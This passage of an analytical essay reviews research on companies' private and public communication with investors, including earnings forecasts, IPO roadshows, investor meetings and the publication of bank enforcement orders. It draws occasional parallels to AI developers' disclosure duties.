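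Hu and Li find that private and public guidance play different roles in managing expectations, which suggests that one does not simply replace the other. But their study does not compare companies that had to publish a forecast with companies that did not. A company whose profit has risen by 20% does not have to publish one, and private guidance may be most common among such companies. Researchers could test this by comparing meetings at Shenzhen companies just above and just below the 50% threshold. They would need to allow for managers who adjust their accounts to stay below it.

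### Visits that improve the forecast

A published forecast may change the number of private meetings, but meetings can also change the forecast. Li's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Private communications between financial analysts and firm managers*, examined Chinese companies that forecast their earnings as a range. The range was narrower when analysts and investors had visited the company more often before the forecast.

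Managers apparently learn from their visitors. A manager knows the company's own orders, but an analyst who has toured ten competitors may know more about demand across the industry. The link between visits and forecast precision was stronger at companies with more uncertain prospects and at companies less able to process information themselves, which would have the most to learn. Li found little support for the alternative explanation that managers give precise forecasts to impress investors.

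A narrow range can still be inaccurate, and managers who are already confident about their figures may welcome more visitors. Li used several statistical methods to address the second problem, including a test that left out managers with a record of precise forecasts, but none is as convincing as an experiment that assigned visits at random would be.

If managers do learn from visitors, it is harder to detect whether forecasts replace visits, and any replacement may not last. Suppose a company forecasts a profit of 80 to 120 million yuan when it has had no visitors and 95 to 105 million when it has had many. Analysts read the narrow forecast, decide they no longer need to visit, and stay away. The next forecast goes back to 80 to 120 million, which gives the analysts a reason to return. A researcher with only one year of data would see either the forecast replacing visits in the first year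 or a vague forecast prompting them in the second.

If companies with precise forecasts also receive many visitors, the forecasts may have attracted the visitors, or earlier visits may have helped the companies make better forecasts. AI developers could learn from outsiders too. A government tester who has examined several companies' models may help one developer set a more exact risk threshold. That threshold would then result partly from private communication, even though it might seem to replace it.

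### Private previews in Japan

Japan should be a good place to look for public forecasts replacing private contact with investors, because nearly all listed companies there publish forecasts. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Revision of Practical Guidance for Disclosure of Earnings Forecasts* describes forecasting the next year alongside results as established practice for listed companies. Companies must also publish any significant revision.

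Companies continued to give private guidance despite publishing forecasts. The Financial Services Agency (2017), Japan's financial regulator, argued for a fair disclosure rule by citing recent action against securities firms that had used inside information to solicit trades from clients. Companies had given unpublished earnings information only to these firms' analysts. The cases are too few to show how common the practice was, but they do show that a public forecast did not satisfy everyone. An annual forecast is soon out of date, so an analyst who hears how the current quarter is going has an advantage over one who has only read the forecast.

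Japan's Fair Disclosure Rule took effect in April 2018. The Financial Services Agency's *Fair Disclosure Rule Guidelines* (2018) require companies to control unpublished information that is precise and likely to materially affect the price of their securities. Companies may still discuss general strategy in private, and the exceptions for mosaic information and confidential recipients resemble those in Regulation Fair Disclosure.

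A Japanese research project studied how this rule and earlier guidelines affected analysts' interviews with companies. Its *2019 Fiscal Year Final Research Report* found that managers' forecasts became timelier and more conservative, and suggested that the changes had made access to information more equal by ending some analysts' "preview interviews". It based that suggestion on forecasts and market reactions, but a count of interviews would have been better evidence. Some analysts may have held the same interviews earlier in the quarter, or asked about strategy instead.

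The improvement came after new limits on private contact, but companies were already issuing forecasts. American companies could respond to Regulation Fair Disclosure by saying nothing, as about half of the companies that had given private guidance did in Wang's 2007 study. Japanese companies were less free to do this because investors expected a forecast every year. This may explain why more information became public in Japan, although no study has compared the two countries directly. The new caution still gives investors a reason to ask questions privately, because a manager who publishes a low forecast can hint at the likelier figure in private.

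### Why American companies publish trends without numbers

US companies must discuss known trends that are likely to affect their business, but they usually don't have to give figures. A company that expects revenue to grow by 12% instead of 20% may write that growth could slow.

The fear of lawsuits encourages this vagueness. In an invented example, a public revenue forecast is worth 4 to a company because it raises the share price, but there is a 30% chance that the forecast proves too high and lawsuits cost the company 20. The expected legal cost is 6, so publishing the forecast loses the company 2. Publishing a sentence saying that growth could slow is worth 1 and costs almost nothing. Telling analysts the forecast by telephone is worth 3, and the expected legal cost is only 1 because there is no document to show a court. The company publishes the sentence and makes the call, for a total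 gain of about 3.

Legal protection can change the choice. If it cut the cost of lawsuits from 20 to 2, publishing the forecast would be worth 3.4 to the company, which is more than calling would be worth.

Congress tried to provide such protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The Act's safe harbour for forward-looking statements makes it harder for investors to win a lawsuit over a forecast that turned out wrong. Broadly, it protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, and forecasts that investors cannot prove the company knew to be false. The safe harbour reflected a long shift in SEC policy, from banning projections in official filings to encouraging them by 1978.

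The safe harbour has itself produced some vague disclosure, because companies have to publish warnings to benefit from it. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the risk sections of company reports "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", Mondaq reported. He complained that legal teams list every generic hazard, from natural disasters to geopolitical tension, to avoid being sued for failing to warn. This is a regulator's opinion and not a measurement, but AI developers also have to describe risks, and their lawyers could do the same.

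### Initial share offerings

The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public. The usual reason is that investors have too little history to check a new company's predictions against. Rose (2023), in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, argues that the exclusion protects naive investors but harms careful ones who want forecasts and lack the connections to get them.

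A company is allowed to put a forecast in its prospectus, the official document that describes the offering, but lawyers strongly advise against it. *Finding an Alternative Path* (Alhusaini, Blankespoor and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of three years of prospectuses that found no financial projections, only "vague narrative disclosure" in response to the rules on trends.

The projections reach investors another way, through analysts at the banks selling the shares. Managers meet these analysts before the offering, and a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, quoted by Alhusaini and colleagues, describes managers giving them projections for the next several years. According to Rose, companies know that the analysts will then pass on information about the forecasts to potential investors in private conversations. The analysts typically publish nothing until 25 days after the offering.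 Regulation Fair Disclosure does not prevent any of this, because it applies only to companies that are already public.

The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2012) with Morgan Stanley, the lead bank in Facebook's May 2012 offering, records the process in unusual detail. Facebook filed an amended prospectus that warned of negative revenue trends linked to mobile advertising. Its treasurer then called analysts and gave them more detailed estimates of the effect on second-quarter and full-year revenue, according to American Banker's *Morgan Stanley Fined $5 Million by Massachusetts on Facebook IPO*. Shine reported that the treasurer called about 20 analysts and that the filing contained no numerical forecast.

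A Morgan Stanley banker also discussed with Facebook's lawyers and finance chief how to release the new information without seeming to keep the trend behind it from some investors, according to NDTV's report on the order. William Galvin, the state's securities regulator, said the new figures then reached institutional investors through the analysts.

Massachusetts fined the bank because of the banker's role, which Galvin called a clear violation of a 2003 settlement between regulators and Wall Street firms (Fortune, 2012). The case therefore did not establish that a company is barred from phoning analysts with figures missing from its prospectus.

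### What companies show at the roadshow

A single case cannot show how common the practice is. Alhusaini and colleagues provide broader evidence from roadshows, the presentations that companies give to investors before an offering. They studied the slides that 942 companies used between 2011 and 2020. Roadshows are only partly private. Investors attend by invitation, but anyone can watch a recording online for about two weeks. Companies usually do not have to file the slides, and few people can find them afterwards.

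The researchers found that 37.6% of the companies gave numerical financial targets in their slides. They checked the prospectuses of a random 5% of these companies and found none of the targets there. The sample was only about 18 companies, but the result fits the earlier review of prospectuses.

The targets were vague, which fits the advice in legal articles to call projections "models" and to label the years 1, 2 and 3 instead of naming them. Fewer than 3% of the companies with targets gave a date for reaching them. Most described profit margins in an unspecified "long term", so an investor could never prove that the company had missed its deadline. An earlier study by three of the same researchers found that prospectuses contain a higher proportion of forward-looking words than roadshow presentations do. Together, the two studies suggest that the prospectus contains more forward-looking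 language and the presentation contains more forward-looking numbers.

Investors and analysts seem to have used the targets. In offerings with more targets, share prices rose more and analysts' forecasts were closer together. These are correlations, and companies with better prospects may have offered more targets. The targets were also very optimistic. Only 13% of companies ever reached the low end of their target for operating profit, so companies were no more candid when they moved forecasts out of the official document.

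Within a year of listing, 82.5% of the companies that had shown targets had begun to give public guidance, as had 29.6% of the others. Together they made up about half of the sample. The safe harbour is one possible reason, since it starts to protect a company after its offering. But Regulation Fair Disclosure starts to apply at the same time and makes private guidance risky. The figures don't show how much of the change was due to the legal protection and how much to the ban on private guidance.

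### When a company cannot stay silent

Companies have a different choice when they join the stock market by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell company that raises money and then looks for a private business to merge with. Yuchi Yao's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) covers 709 conference calls about such mergers. About 12% of the sentences in the calls were about the future, and most of these were specific. The carmaker Polestar, for example, gave target launch years for three future models, and two of those targets proved too optimistic.

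Many companies assumed that the safe harbour covered these mergers, although SEC staff noted in a statement that far from all lawyers and commentators saw a legal advantage over ordinary offerings. In January 2024 the SEC adopted rules that made the safe harbour unavailable to SPACs (Cooley PubCo, 2024). Comparing calls before and after the change would be a good test of whether liability makes public forecasts vaguer, but Yao's estimates of the rule's effects come from a simulation.

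Rose had warned that removing the protection would not put SPAC mergers in the same legal position as ordinary offerings. State corporate law requires a board to disclose the projections it relied on when it asks shareholders to approve a merger, so the company cannot avoid liability by withholding them. It can only make them more accurate, more cautious or less definite.

AI developers are in a similar position under SB 53, which requires them to publish a framework even if doing so is legally risky. The statute's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith gives them some protection, much as the safe harbour does for listed companies. The exception does not protect them from investors' lawsuits under securities law, and the safe harbour does not cover a developer's forecasts when it first sells shares to the public. The European Code reduces the risk by keeping developers' forecasts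 confidential.

The American rules on offerings may change. In May 2026 Atkins asked for ideas on reforming them, including the limits on what companies may say before an offering, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* (2026). Rose had already set out two ways to deal with the safe harbour. The SEC could extend it to initial offerings, which would make it safer to publish a forecast. Or it could keep initial offerings excluded and require companies to publish any projections they give to the banks selling their shares. The second option would give everyone the projections that banks receive privately, but companies could then be sued over them, so some might give the banks fewer numbers.

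## What is said in private meetings: meeting notes, surveys and experiments

Private talks with investors continued alongside required forecasts. Whether a published document could replace those talks depends on what people say in them. A few researchers have studied this more directly by recording investors' questions, reading an asset manager's notes, surveying the people who hold the meetings, or testing how those people would answer a fictional investor.

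### What investors ask

For *What Do Investors Ask Managers Privately?*, Park and Soltes (2017) placed an observer inside two American companies, a biotechnology firm worth nearly $1 billion and a large defence contractor. The observer, who had worked in investor relations for more than a decade, sat behind the executives and wrote down investors' questions. The study covers over 1,200 of them. To protect the executives from regulators, the researchers agreed not to record the answers.

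At the biotechnology firm, investors asked 949 questions in 66 meetings:

| What the investor wanted | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More detail on something already public | 77% | Whether the product came from the same batch as the one used in the trials |
| A reaction to the investor's own idea | 9% | Whether an acquisition looked more attractive than buying back shares |
| A more recent figure than the published one | 6% | How much cash the company had now |
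| A sense of how the managers think, or a fact that was easy to look up | About 8% together | What keeps the managers awake at night; who the largest shareholders are |

Most questions therefore began with something the company had already published. An investor who had not read about the trials would not have known to ask about the batch.

Investors made few requests for newer figures, but 59% of the meetings included at least one. These requests are the riskiest for managers to answer under Regulation Fair Disclosure. Twenty-six investors asked the biotechnology firm for its current cash balance, and Park and Soltes suggest that publishing it more than once a quarter might serve investors better.

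Investors and analysts asked the defence contractor 228 questions on five public conference calls and 278 in private meetings. On the public calls, 93% of the questions were requests for more detail, compared with 71% in private. Nobody on the public calls asked for a newer figure or a fact they could have looked up. The private questions were shorter and less friendly. However, nobody asked questions in both settings, so the difference may partly reflect who was asking. Public calls also tend to follow the release of results, when the figures are new.

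Brown, Call and colleagues (2018), in *Managing the Narrative*, surveyed 610 investor relations officers, who manage companies' dealings with investors. The officers prepare scripts and answers for public calls, and many value hearing from analysts beforehand which questions to expect. One officer said that a company with bad news can phone analysts before the public call so that nobody asks an embarrassing question on it. Private conversations of this kind make the public call less informative.

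About 82% of the companies surveyed hold private "call-backs" with investors and analysts after the public call. Companies thus regularly talk privately after releasing new information, as the models of complementarity predict, but the survey cannot show how many private calls they would hold without the release. Only 14.5% of the officers approached gave complete answers, and those who value private contact may have been more likely to reply.

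### What the answers are worth

*What Are We Meeting For?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2015) uses records of every one-to-one meeting between investors and senior managers at a mid-sized company listed in New York. Between November 2004 and March 2010 the company held 935 such meetings with 340 investors, and the chief executive attended 831. More than half of the investors came only once. Seven came at least 15 times, and four of those were hedge funds, which often hold shares briefly and can bet on a fall in the price. Investors who traded heavily were especially likely to get a meeting, probably because brokers arrange many of these meetings and earn commission on trades.

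The researchers compared investors' trades in each quarter with later changes in the share price. When the investors at that quarter's meetings had bought more than usual, the company's shares later beat those of similar companies by about 3.1% a month. Otherwise they lagged by about 3.5% a month. In quarters when the same investors did not attend a meeting, their trades did not predict how the shares would perform, so general skill is unlikely to explain the results.

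These estimates use only 57 months of share prices, and the difference between quarters with and without a meeting was not quite statistically significant by the usual test. Investors might also ask for a meeting when they already know something. Solomon and Soltes found a similar pattern for meetings at conferences, where neither side had chosen the date, but investors could still decide whether to attend.

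Only hedge funds traded better after meeting the managers. If the managers had been revealing takeovers or profit figures, almost any listener could have profited. Solomon and Soltes think hedge funds more likely asked better questions or combined the answers with other research. They also argue that a company willing to hand over its records is probably careful about what it says, so meetings at other companies might be more useful to investors. But this company was also unusual in how often its chief executive met investors, about 153 times a year against an average of 46 in an industry survey.

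A March 2015 abstract of *What Are We Meeting For?* adds that investors gained more from meetings when the company's prospects were more uncertain and when more public information was available. The second finding fits the idea of a mosaic, in which a manager's remark that one factory is running late means more to somebody who already knows how much each factory produces. It would be some of the most direct evidence that public disclosure and private meetings complement each other, but a full draft from the same month does not include the test. There may also be more public information when a lot is happening at the company, which would give investors more to ask about anyway.

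Becht, Franks and Wagner (2026), in *What Do Investors Learn in Private Meetings?*, instead studied one investor's meetings with many companies. Standard Life Investments, a British asset manager, gave them its funds' daily holdings and notes on about 4,700 meetings from 2007 to 2015. In 3,410 of the meetings, its analysts spoke mainly with senior executives. In the other 1,285, governance specialists usually spoke with chairmen and other directors, often because the specialists had concerns about the company.

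The funds that traded around the meetings with executives increased their holdings by an average of 3.2% a day, while those that traded around the governance meetings cut theirs by 2.3% a day. Trades around meetings with executives earned 0.15% to 0.19% per position within about a week, compared with 0.07% for trades around governance meetings. Most positions did not change, and the funds traded less when the notes were open to different interpretations.

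Becht and colleagues also built hypothetical portfolios based on the funds' trades. Portfolios informed by meetings beat the market benchmark by 1.8% a month, compared with 0.49% for those without meetings. The actual profits are a better guide to what the meetings were worth to Standard Life, because its funds often did not act on what they heard.

Standard Life profited from its meetings even though it was not a hedge fund. Solomon and Soltes might have missed gains like these because they could see only quarterly changes in holdings, which do not show shares bought and sold within the same quarter. Or Standard Life may have been better than most at using what it heard, and notes from one asset manager are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

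### Judgements that do not fit a form

Becht and colleagues used a large language model to classify the information in the notes as soft (67%) or hard (33%). In the conclusions that fund managers drew from the meetings, the soft share was 79%.

One note from December 2015 describes a meeting with the chairman of Carillion, a construction company. He had just returned from Lesotho via a Thai spa, admitted that the company had made little progress on strategy, and struck the specialist as a "light touch". Two weeks later, Standard Life's analyst downgraded the shares from hold to sell, and Carillion collapsed in January 2018. The researchers chose this example knowing how it ended, so it illustrates soft information but doesn't show how often such impressions turn out to be wrong.

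The 67% figure describes what analysts wrote down, which may differ from what people said. An analyst writing for colleagues who already have the company's accounts has little reason to copy out the numbers, and this would make the meetings look less quantitative than they were.

Omissions matter more for illegal disclosures, because an analyst who had heard something improper would have good reason not to put it in writing. The language model and the researchers found only 17 meetings, or 0.4%, that touched on nonpublic information likely to move the share price, such as the next day's earnings or the departure of a chief executive. Becht, Franks and Wagner's *The Benefits of Access* (2024) explains that in Britain an investor who hears such information has to stop trading in the shares for a time. The funds did not trade unusually around these meetings, but 17 meetings are too few to rule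 out some misuse. Becht and colleagues accept that the notes may not reflect the full conversations, so 0.4% is best treated as a minimum.

The Standard Life evidence is especially relevant to mandatory disclosure because British law, unlike Regulation Fair Disclosure, requires listed companies to publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible. Standard Life's meetings remained valuable under that duty, so private exchange can continue under a strict duty to publish. Without a comparison group, however, we can't tell whether the duty increased or reduced private exchange.

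### Body language or detailed answers

Michael Durney and his co-authors surveyed more than 300 institutional investors, who averaged 20 years of experience and 23 private meetings a quarter. The investors rated tone of voice and body language as significantly more informative than managers' prepared remarks, according to Durney's article in the trade magazine IR Impact, *How IROs can navigate potentially perilous private meetings*. They also said they learned more from explanations of strategy and past results than from updated earnings guidance or comments on their financial models.

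The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine doubts that body language matters so much. In *Hedge Funds Meet With Companies* (2025), he suspects that "tone and body language" is mostly a polite name for useful answers to detailed questions, which managers have decided are not material. The biotechnology firm's investors mostly asked about details, which supports him. Telephone calls also make up 57% of American companies' private investor meetings, according to research reported in IR Impact's *IR papers* (2021). This supports him too, because callers can hear a manager hesitate but cannot see his body language.

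Managers can also adjust their voices to suit their aims, so an investor who relies on tone may be responding to a sales technique. The same article describes a study in which Blake Steenhoven used speech-analysis software and found that managers spoke faster and at a higher pitch when persuading new investors to buy. They lowered their pitch when persuading existing investors to stay.

A US-based investor quoted by Levine said that the main benefit of private meetings used to be hearing what other investors asked, but that the questions had become too narrow to reveal much. A European investor complained that chief executives now mostly repeat what they have said in public.

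Surveys are good at showing why people seek meetings but less reliable on what changes their decisions. Becht and colleagues cite a survey by Durney's team as suggesting that information from environmental, social and governance meetings does not affect trading, but Standard Life's funds clearly sold shares around governance meetings. Both findings could be right, since the two groups of investors worked under different laws, but people may also misjudge what influences them.

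Brokerage analysts, who publish research for clients, seem to depend on private contact more than investors do. In *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell‐Side Financial Analysts*, a survey of 365 brokerage analysts, over half reported direct contact with the chief executive or finance chief of a typical company at least five times a year. IR Impact's *Inside the black box of analyst decision making* (2014) reports that analysts who work for investors put more weight on financial reports than on relationships with management.

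Soltes's *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts* (2014) concludes from one large company's records that brokerage analysts valued private contact for reasons beyond help with forecasting its results. Soltes found that the analysts who met the company's managers had less experience overall and covered fewer companies, but had followed this one for longer. They may have been deepening their knowledge of a company they already understood.

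### Different answers to the same question

In *Behind Closed Doors*, Asay, Clor-Proell and Durney ran controlled experiments with investor relations officers. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Reg FD's Dilemma*, covers two experiments with 273 officers. The officers told preferred investors more than other investors on several topics, even though the investors asked identical questions and the officers thought them equally knowledgeable.

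The SEC and the officers' professional body advise companies to consider, before a meeting, which facts are material. Prompting officers to do this either had no effect or widened the gap between preferred and other investors.

An early experiment with 133 officers, described by IR Impact, suggests why. When officers had to decide on the spot whether to share information that might or might not be material, most were unlikely to tell anyone. After assessing the information carefully, they were much more willing to tell preferred investors. Asay's explanation is that an officer who has already decided that a fact falls in a grey area finds it easier to justify sharing it with a preferred investor. Officers who had not assessed the information beforehand later changed their view of how material it was to justify having said nothing.

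The questions were identical, so the experiments can show that the investor's status caused the different answers. The effect may be a different size in real meetings, because the officers were answering hypothetical questions and could not lose a shareholder or attract an investigation by answering badly.

Real officers do withhold information from investors and analysts. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, about 20% said that at least several times a week they refuse to answer a question fully because of Regulation Fair Disclosure. Access also depends on the type of investor. About 70% would very probably give a large investment firm private access to senior managers, compared with 39% for a hedge fund.

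One remedy for unequal answers is to publish the meetings. Solomon and Soltes suggest releasing transcripts, and Asay and his co-authors suggest that the SEC could require companies to broadcast investor meetings online, as the insurer Progressive already does. Becht and colleagues object that this would undermine investors' efforts to oversee companies.

Durney's own research supports part of that objection. Managers become more self-conscious and less willing to share bad news when they speak to larger groups, according to the Tippie College of Business at the University of Iowa, where he teaches. A broadcast would give every investor the same answer, but that answer might be more positive, like the published accounts in Shenzhen.

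### What a reporting duty could absorb

Requests for newer figures are the easiest part of a private exchange to replace with public disclosure. If the biotechnology firm had published its cash balance every month, most of the 26 investors who asked for it would have had little reason to. An AI developer could likewise publish the date it finishes testing a model. Publication would reduce these requests only while the information was current, and investors would still want to know about the next month.

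Some investors asked about facts that were already public because asking was quicker than looking them up. The biotechnology firm's existing shareholders seldom did so. Clearer documents might reduce these questions, but a legal duty to publish the same facts again would not.

These two types of question, together with those about how managers think, made up about 14% of what the biotechnology firm's investors asked. Even if better reports had answered all of them, the other 86% would have remained. These percentages don't measure the questions' value, and one answer about cash might matter more than twenty about manufacturing.

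Mandatory disclosure has more trouble replacing private requests for detail, even though many of the answers are hard facts. A law could require a company to say which batch it used in a trial, but legislators would have to foresee the question. When a developer publishes test results under SB 53, a reader may want to know how many attempts the model had at each task or whether the testers had switched off its safeguards. Publishing answers as questions arise would replace more of the private exchange than a longer standard form would. This would work better for officials than for investors, who often keep their questions private so that competitors cannot guess what they plan to buy. An investor who wants a reaction to a takeover idea will not ask for it in public.

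Judgements about people are the hardest part of private meetings to replace with disclosure. Standard Life's governance meetings are probably the closest parallel here to the conversations an official might have with an AI developer, because they covered audit, compliance and whether directors were paying attention. A developer can name in its framework the executive who can delay a launch. An official can learn something about whether that executive would do so by asking about the last time a safety team wanted more time, and by noticing who answers.

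## When a regulator's private dealings with firms are published: banks and medicines

Bank examiners have made judgements like these in private for about two centuries. In 1989 the US Congress made some of this work public by requiring bank regulators to publish their formal orders to troubled banks. In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began publishing its letters declining to approve drugs. Regulators write these orders and letters, whereas developers write the confidential reports that the state AI laws require. The two changes are therefore most useful as evidence of how officials behave when outsiders can read what they write.

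### The private side of bank supervision

Bank examiners originally checked that a bank's loans were sound and that the cash in its vault existed. At the time, a rumour could start a run on a bank, and Tahyar (2018), in *Are Banking Regulators Special?*, traces the secrecy of examinations to the fear of such runs. When regulators first rated banks, they kept the ratings even from the banks' own managers. By Tahyar's account, the ban on a bank revealing its rating rests on a regulation from the late 1960s, in which regulators declared examination reports to be their own property. No statute expressly forbids it.

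When an examiner finds a problem, the mildest response usually goes to banks rated two on the five-point scale and the most severe to banks rated four or five (Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues, 2017, *Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management*).

| Response | What happens | Enforceable in court | Public since 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The bank's directors write a plan to fix the problem, in consultation with the supervisor | No | No |
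| Memorandum of understanding | The supervisor drafts an agreement and the directors sign it | No | No |
| Written agreement | The bank consents to a formal list of corrections | Yes | Yes |
| Cease-and-desist order | The supervisor orders corrections, after a hearing if the bank objects | Yes | Yes |

Until August 1989 all four were confidential. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, had proposed publishing the formal ones in 1985. Banks warned of runs, and only 57 of the 768 comment letters supported the idea. The politics changed only after a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, which specialise in mortgages. The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 then required regulators to publish every final order and any later change or termination.

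### Recovering the secret orders

Comparing regulators' conduct before and after the law requires a record of what they did in secret. Willardson and Brunmeier (2006), in *Supervisory Enforcement Actions Since FIRREA and FDICIA*, thought the need for such a record made any comparison impossible. Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy found a way to make the comparison by reading the termination notices. If a regulator had secretly issued an order in 1987 and lifted it in 1990, the notice identified the bank, the type of order and the original date.

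Orders that began and ended before August 1989 left no such notice. In an early draft of *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2019) went back only four years before the law to limit the number of orders they missed. They expected to see most orders from that period because orders usually lasted two to four years. They later added a sample of orders from 1983 and 1984, collected by hand from the National Archives, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*.

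Many orders are probably still missing. The draft's main database contained 193 termination notices for secret orders, covering all the federal regulators. Arthur Beamon, the FDIC's head of enforcement, told Congress in 1990 that his agency alone had started 236 formal actions in 1987, 223 in 1988 and 207 in 1989. His totals probably include penalties on individuals and other measures that the study leaves out, but the gap is still large. Missing orders would make regulators look less active before 1989 than they were, which would exaggerate the increase afterwards.

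### Regulators with an audience

*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022), the published version, concludes that after the law regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on publicly visible signals. In the 2019 draft, a bank that had not yet received an order was about five times as likely to get one in a given quarter after the law as a financially similar bank was before it. Regulators also stepped in after a smaller fall in capital and at a lower level of bad loans.

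The public signals are figures from a bank's accounts. For each figure, the next table compares a bank at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th. A value of 1 means both banks were equally likely to receive an order.

| Figure in the accounts | Relative chance of an order before the law | Relative chance after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans and similar assets (2019 draft) | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| Bad loans and similar assets (later version) | 1.48 | 1.75 |
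| Capital ratio (2019 draft) | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Return on assets (2019 draft) | About 1 | 0.76 |

While orders were secret, a bank with plenty of capital was almost as likely to receive one as a bank with little, but afterwards it was about half as likely. In the revised study, the increase for bad loans remained but was half as large, at 0.27 instead of 0.54.

Orders also grew 46% longer, and a reader needed another five and a half years of education to understand them. They contained more boilerplate, so the public did not necessarily learn more from the extra words.

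The 1989 law that required publication also gave regulators new powers and larger fines, and banks were in trouble at the time. Willardson and Brunmeier counted 592 formal actions against institutions in 1992 and 81 in 1996, once the industry had recovered. Kleymenova and Tomy still found similar results when they compared the period before publication with 1994 to 1998, after the worst of the crisis.

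Their most persuasive test uses local newspapers. In counties with more newspapers per person, regulators became 40% more likely to issue an order after the law than before it, and they intervened 31% faster. The new powers applied everywhere, so those powers do not easily explain why regulators changed more where more people might read about their actions. Counties with many newspapers may differ in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with regulators caring about their reputation.

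It is less clear why regulators relied on public signals. They may have wanted grounds for action that any outsider could check. Or there may have been a chilling effect, in which bankers told examiners less because they knew an order would now become public. The researchers had no record of what bankers said in examinations, so they could not tell these explanations apart.

Bankers had more to lose. In the 2019 draft, deposits above the insurance limit fell by about 25% at banks that received a published order, compared with similar banks that received none. Insured deposits fell by 15%. Although their capital ratios had improved, banks with published orders also failed 74% faster, or nearly nine months sooner, than banks with secret ones. These averages include both hopeless banks, where early closure can save the insurer money, and banks that would have recovered, where a run wastes it.

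### Did private supervision shrink?

A rise in public orders could mean either less private supervision or more. A supervisor who wants the public to see it act may issue an order where a private memorandum would once have been enough. But a bank that fears publicity may promise more in private to avoid an order, and the supervisor may accept.

Regulators were already moving towards informal action before the law. Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, described the trend in *Prompt and Forceful Regulatory Actions Needed* (1991). Officials at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the regulators, told the auditors that in the mid-1980s they had deliberately chosen to cooperate more with bank managers and impose fewer formal measures. The auditors examined 72 banks that were short of capital in January 1988 and judged that regulators had passed up stronger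 measures in about half the cases.

The auditors thought this leniency did harm. Regulators had used the strongest measures available at 15 of the 22 banks that both rebuilt their capital and fixed the underlying problem, but had stopped short of them at 14 of the 20 that did neither. But the FDIC's *History of the Eighties* describes research that found formal actions changed the behaviour of problem banks about as much as informal ones did. Regulators chose which banks to treat severely, so neither comparison is an experiment.

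Informal action remained common after the law. Fissel and colleagues used confidential FDIC records to count actions over weak capital from 1996 to 2014, and found more informal than formal actions every year. About 1% of the banks the FDIC supervised were under an informal action in a typical year from 2000 to 2007, compared with more than 12% in 2010. Formal actions also rose, from 23 in 2007 to 245 in 2009.

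These figures start seven years after the law took effect, so they cannot show what it changed. The FDIC also gave Congress counts of informal actions for the late 1980s. A proper comparison would need the confidential records for the years between, sorted by the same definitions, and a count of telephone calls and spoken warnings, which may never have been recorded.

Indirect evidence suggests that negotiation and formal orders substitute for each other. Kleymenova and Tomy found that banks far from a regulator's office were more likely to receive an order. They think regulators spend less time negotiating with distant banks before giving up. If so, an order is partly a sign that private talks have failed, and more orders might mean shorter talks.

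Publication also affected which kind of formal action regulators took against banks. A bank would rather the public read that it had reached an agreement with its supervisor than that it had been ordered to stop something. Willardson and Brunmeier found that regulators used fewer cease-and-desist orders relative to written agreements from 1991. Between 2000 and 2005 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued 126 written agreements and 49 cease-and-desist orders. The 1989 law had made the two equally enforceable, so regulators gave up little by choosing a written agreement.

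More recently, public orders have become rarer, with no clear sign that supervisors handled the same problems privately instead. Campbell reports in *Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity* that the number of orders fell over four presidential administrations. "Matters requiring attention", the problems that examiners privately tell a bank to fix, also dropped sharply. The legal scholar David Zaring warned in National Mortgage News' *Enforcement is down under Trump. Is that a problem?* that if supervision shrinks too far, regulators will depend on banks coming to them for advice, such as whom to appoint to the board. Banks would then choose what to discuss with regulators.

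Investors sometimes learn about an informal action from the bank itself. Tahyar writes that banks increasingly disclose private memoranda in their securities filings, with the regulator's consent, when the contents are material to investors. Disclosure under securities law can therefore reveal part of an exchange that banking law keeps confidential.

### Candour and Silicon Valley Bank

The fall in uninsured deposits after published orders gives some support to Prescott's argument that secrecy makes banks more candid. If a bank's admission leads to a published order, the bank may lose a quarter of those deposits.

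But the 1989 law did not make public what banks admitted to examiners. Examination reports, ratings and informal agreements stayed confidential, and only the formal order at the end became public. Kleymenova and Tomy's results therefore show what happens when a regulator must publish its decisions, but they provide little evidence about what bankers would tell an examiner who had to publish the ratings too.

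Opponents of secrecy point to Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that month that supervisors had known of problems since December 2021 and had warned the bank's managers repeatedly during 2022. Investors learned of its condition only days before the collapse. Mehran and Spatt make this delay central to their case for openness in *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

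The supervisors in this case already had the information that secrecy is meant to help them collect, but they did not force the bank to act on it. Lawmakers at the hearing complained that the supervisors had failed to use their legal powers, and Mehran and Spatt find the failure puzzling. A warning is not a formal order, so the 1989 law did not require anyone to publish it, and supervisors could keep the whole matter private by not escalating it.

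Mehran and Spatt believe that if investors had known earlier, they could have pressed the managers or offered their own solutions. They contrast the case with Deutsche Bank, where the press revealed in July 2014 that American regulators were unhappy. The share price fell by 3%, and there was no collapse. Deutsche Bank raised $11.5 billion in new equity that year, and two senior employees attributed this to a whistleblower's attempt to alert investors.

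The two banks were very different, as Mehran and Spatt acknowledge. A public warning about Silicon Valley Bank in December 2021 might have brought in new capital, or it might have caused the same run 15 months earlier. Mehran and Spatt want regulators to disclose problems in normal times, when a bank can still respond, but they leave open what to publish in a crisis. This would be difficult to apply because supervisors would have to know whether they were in normal times or a crisis.

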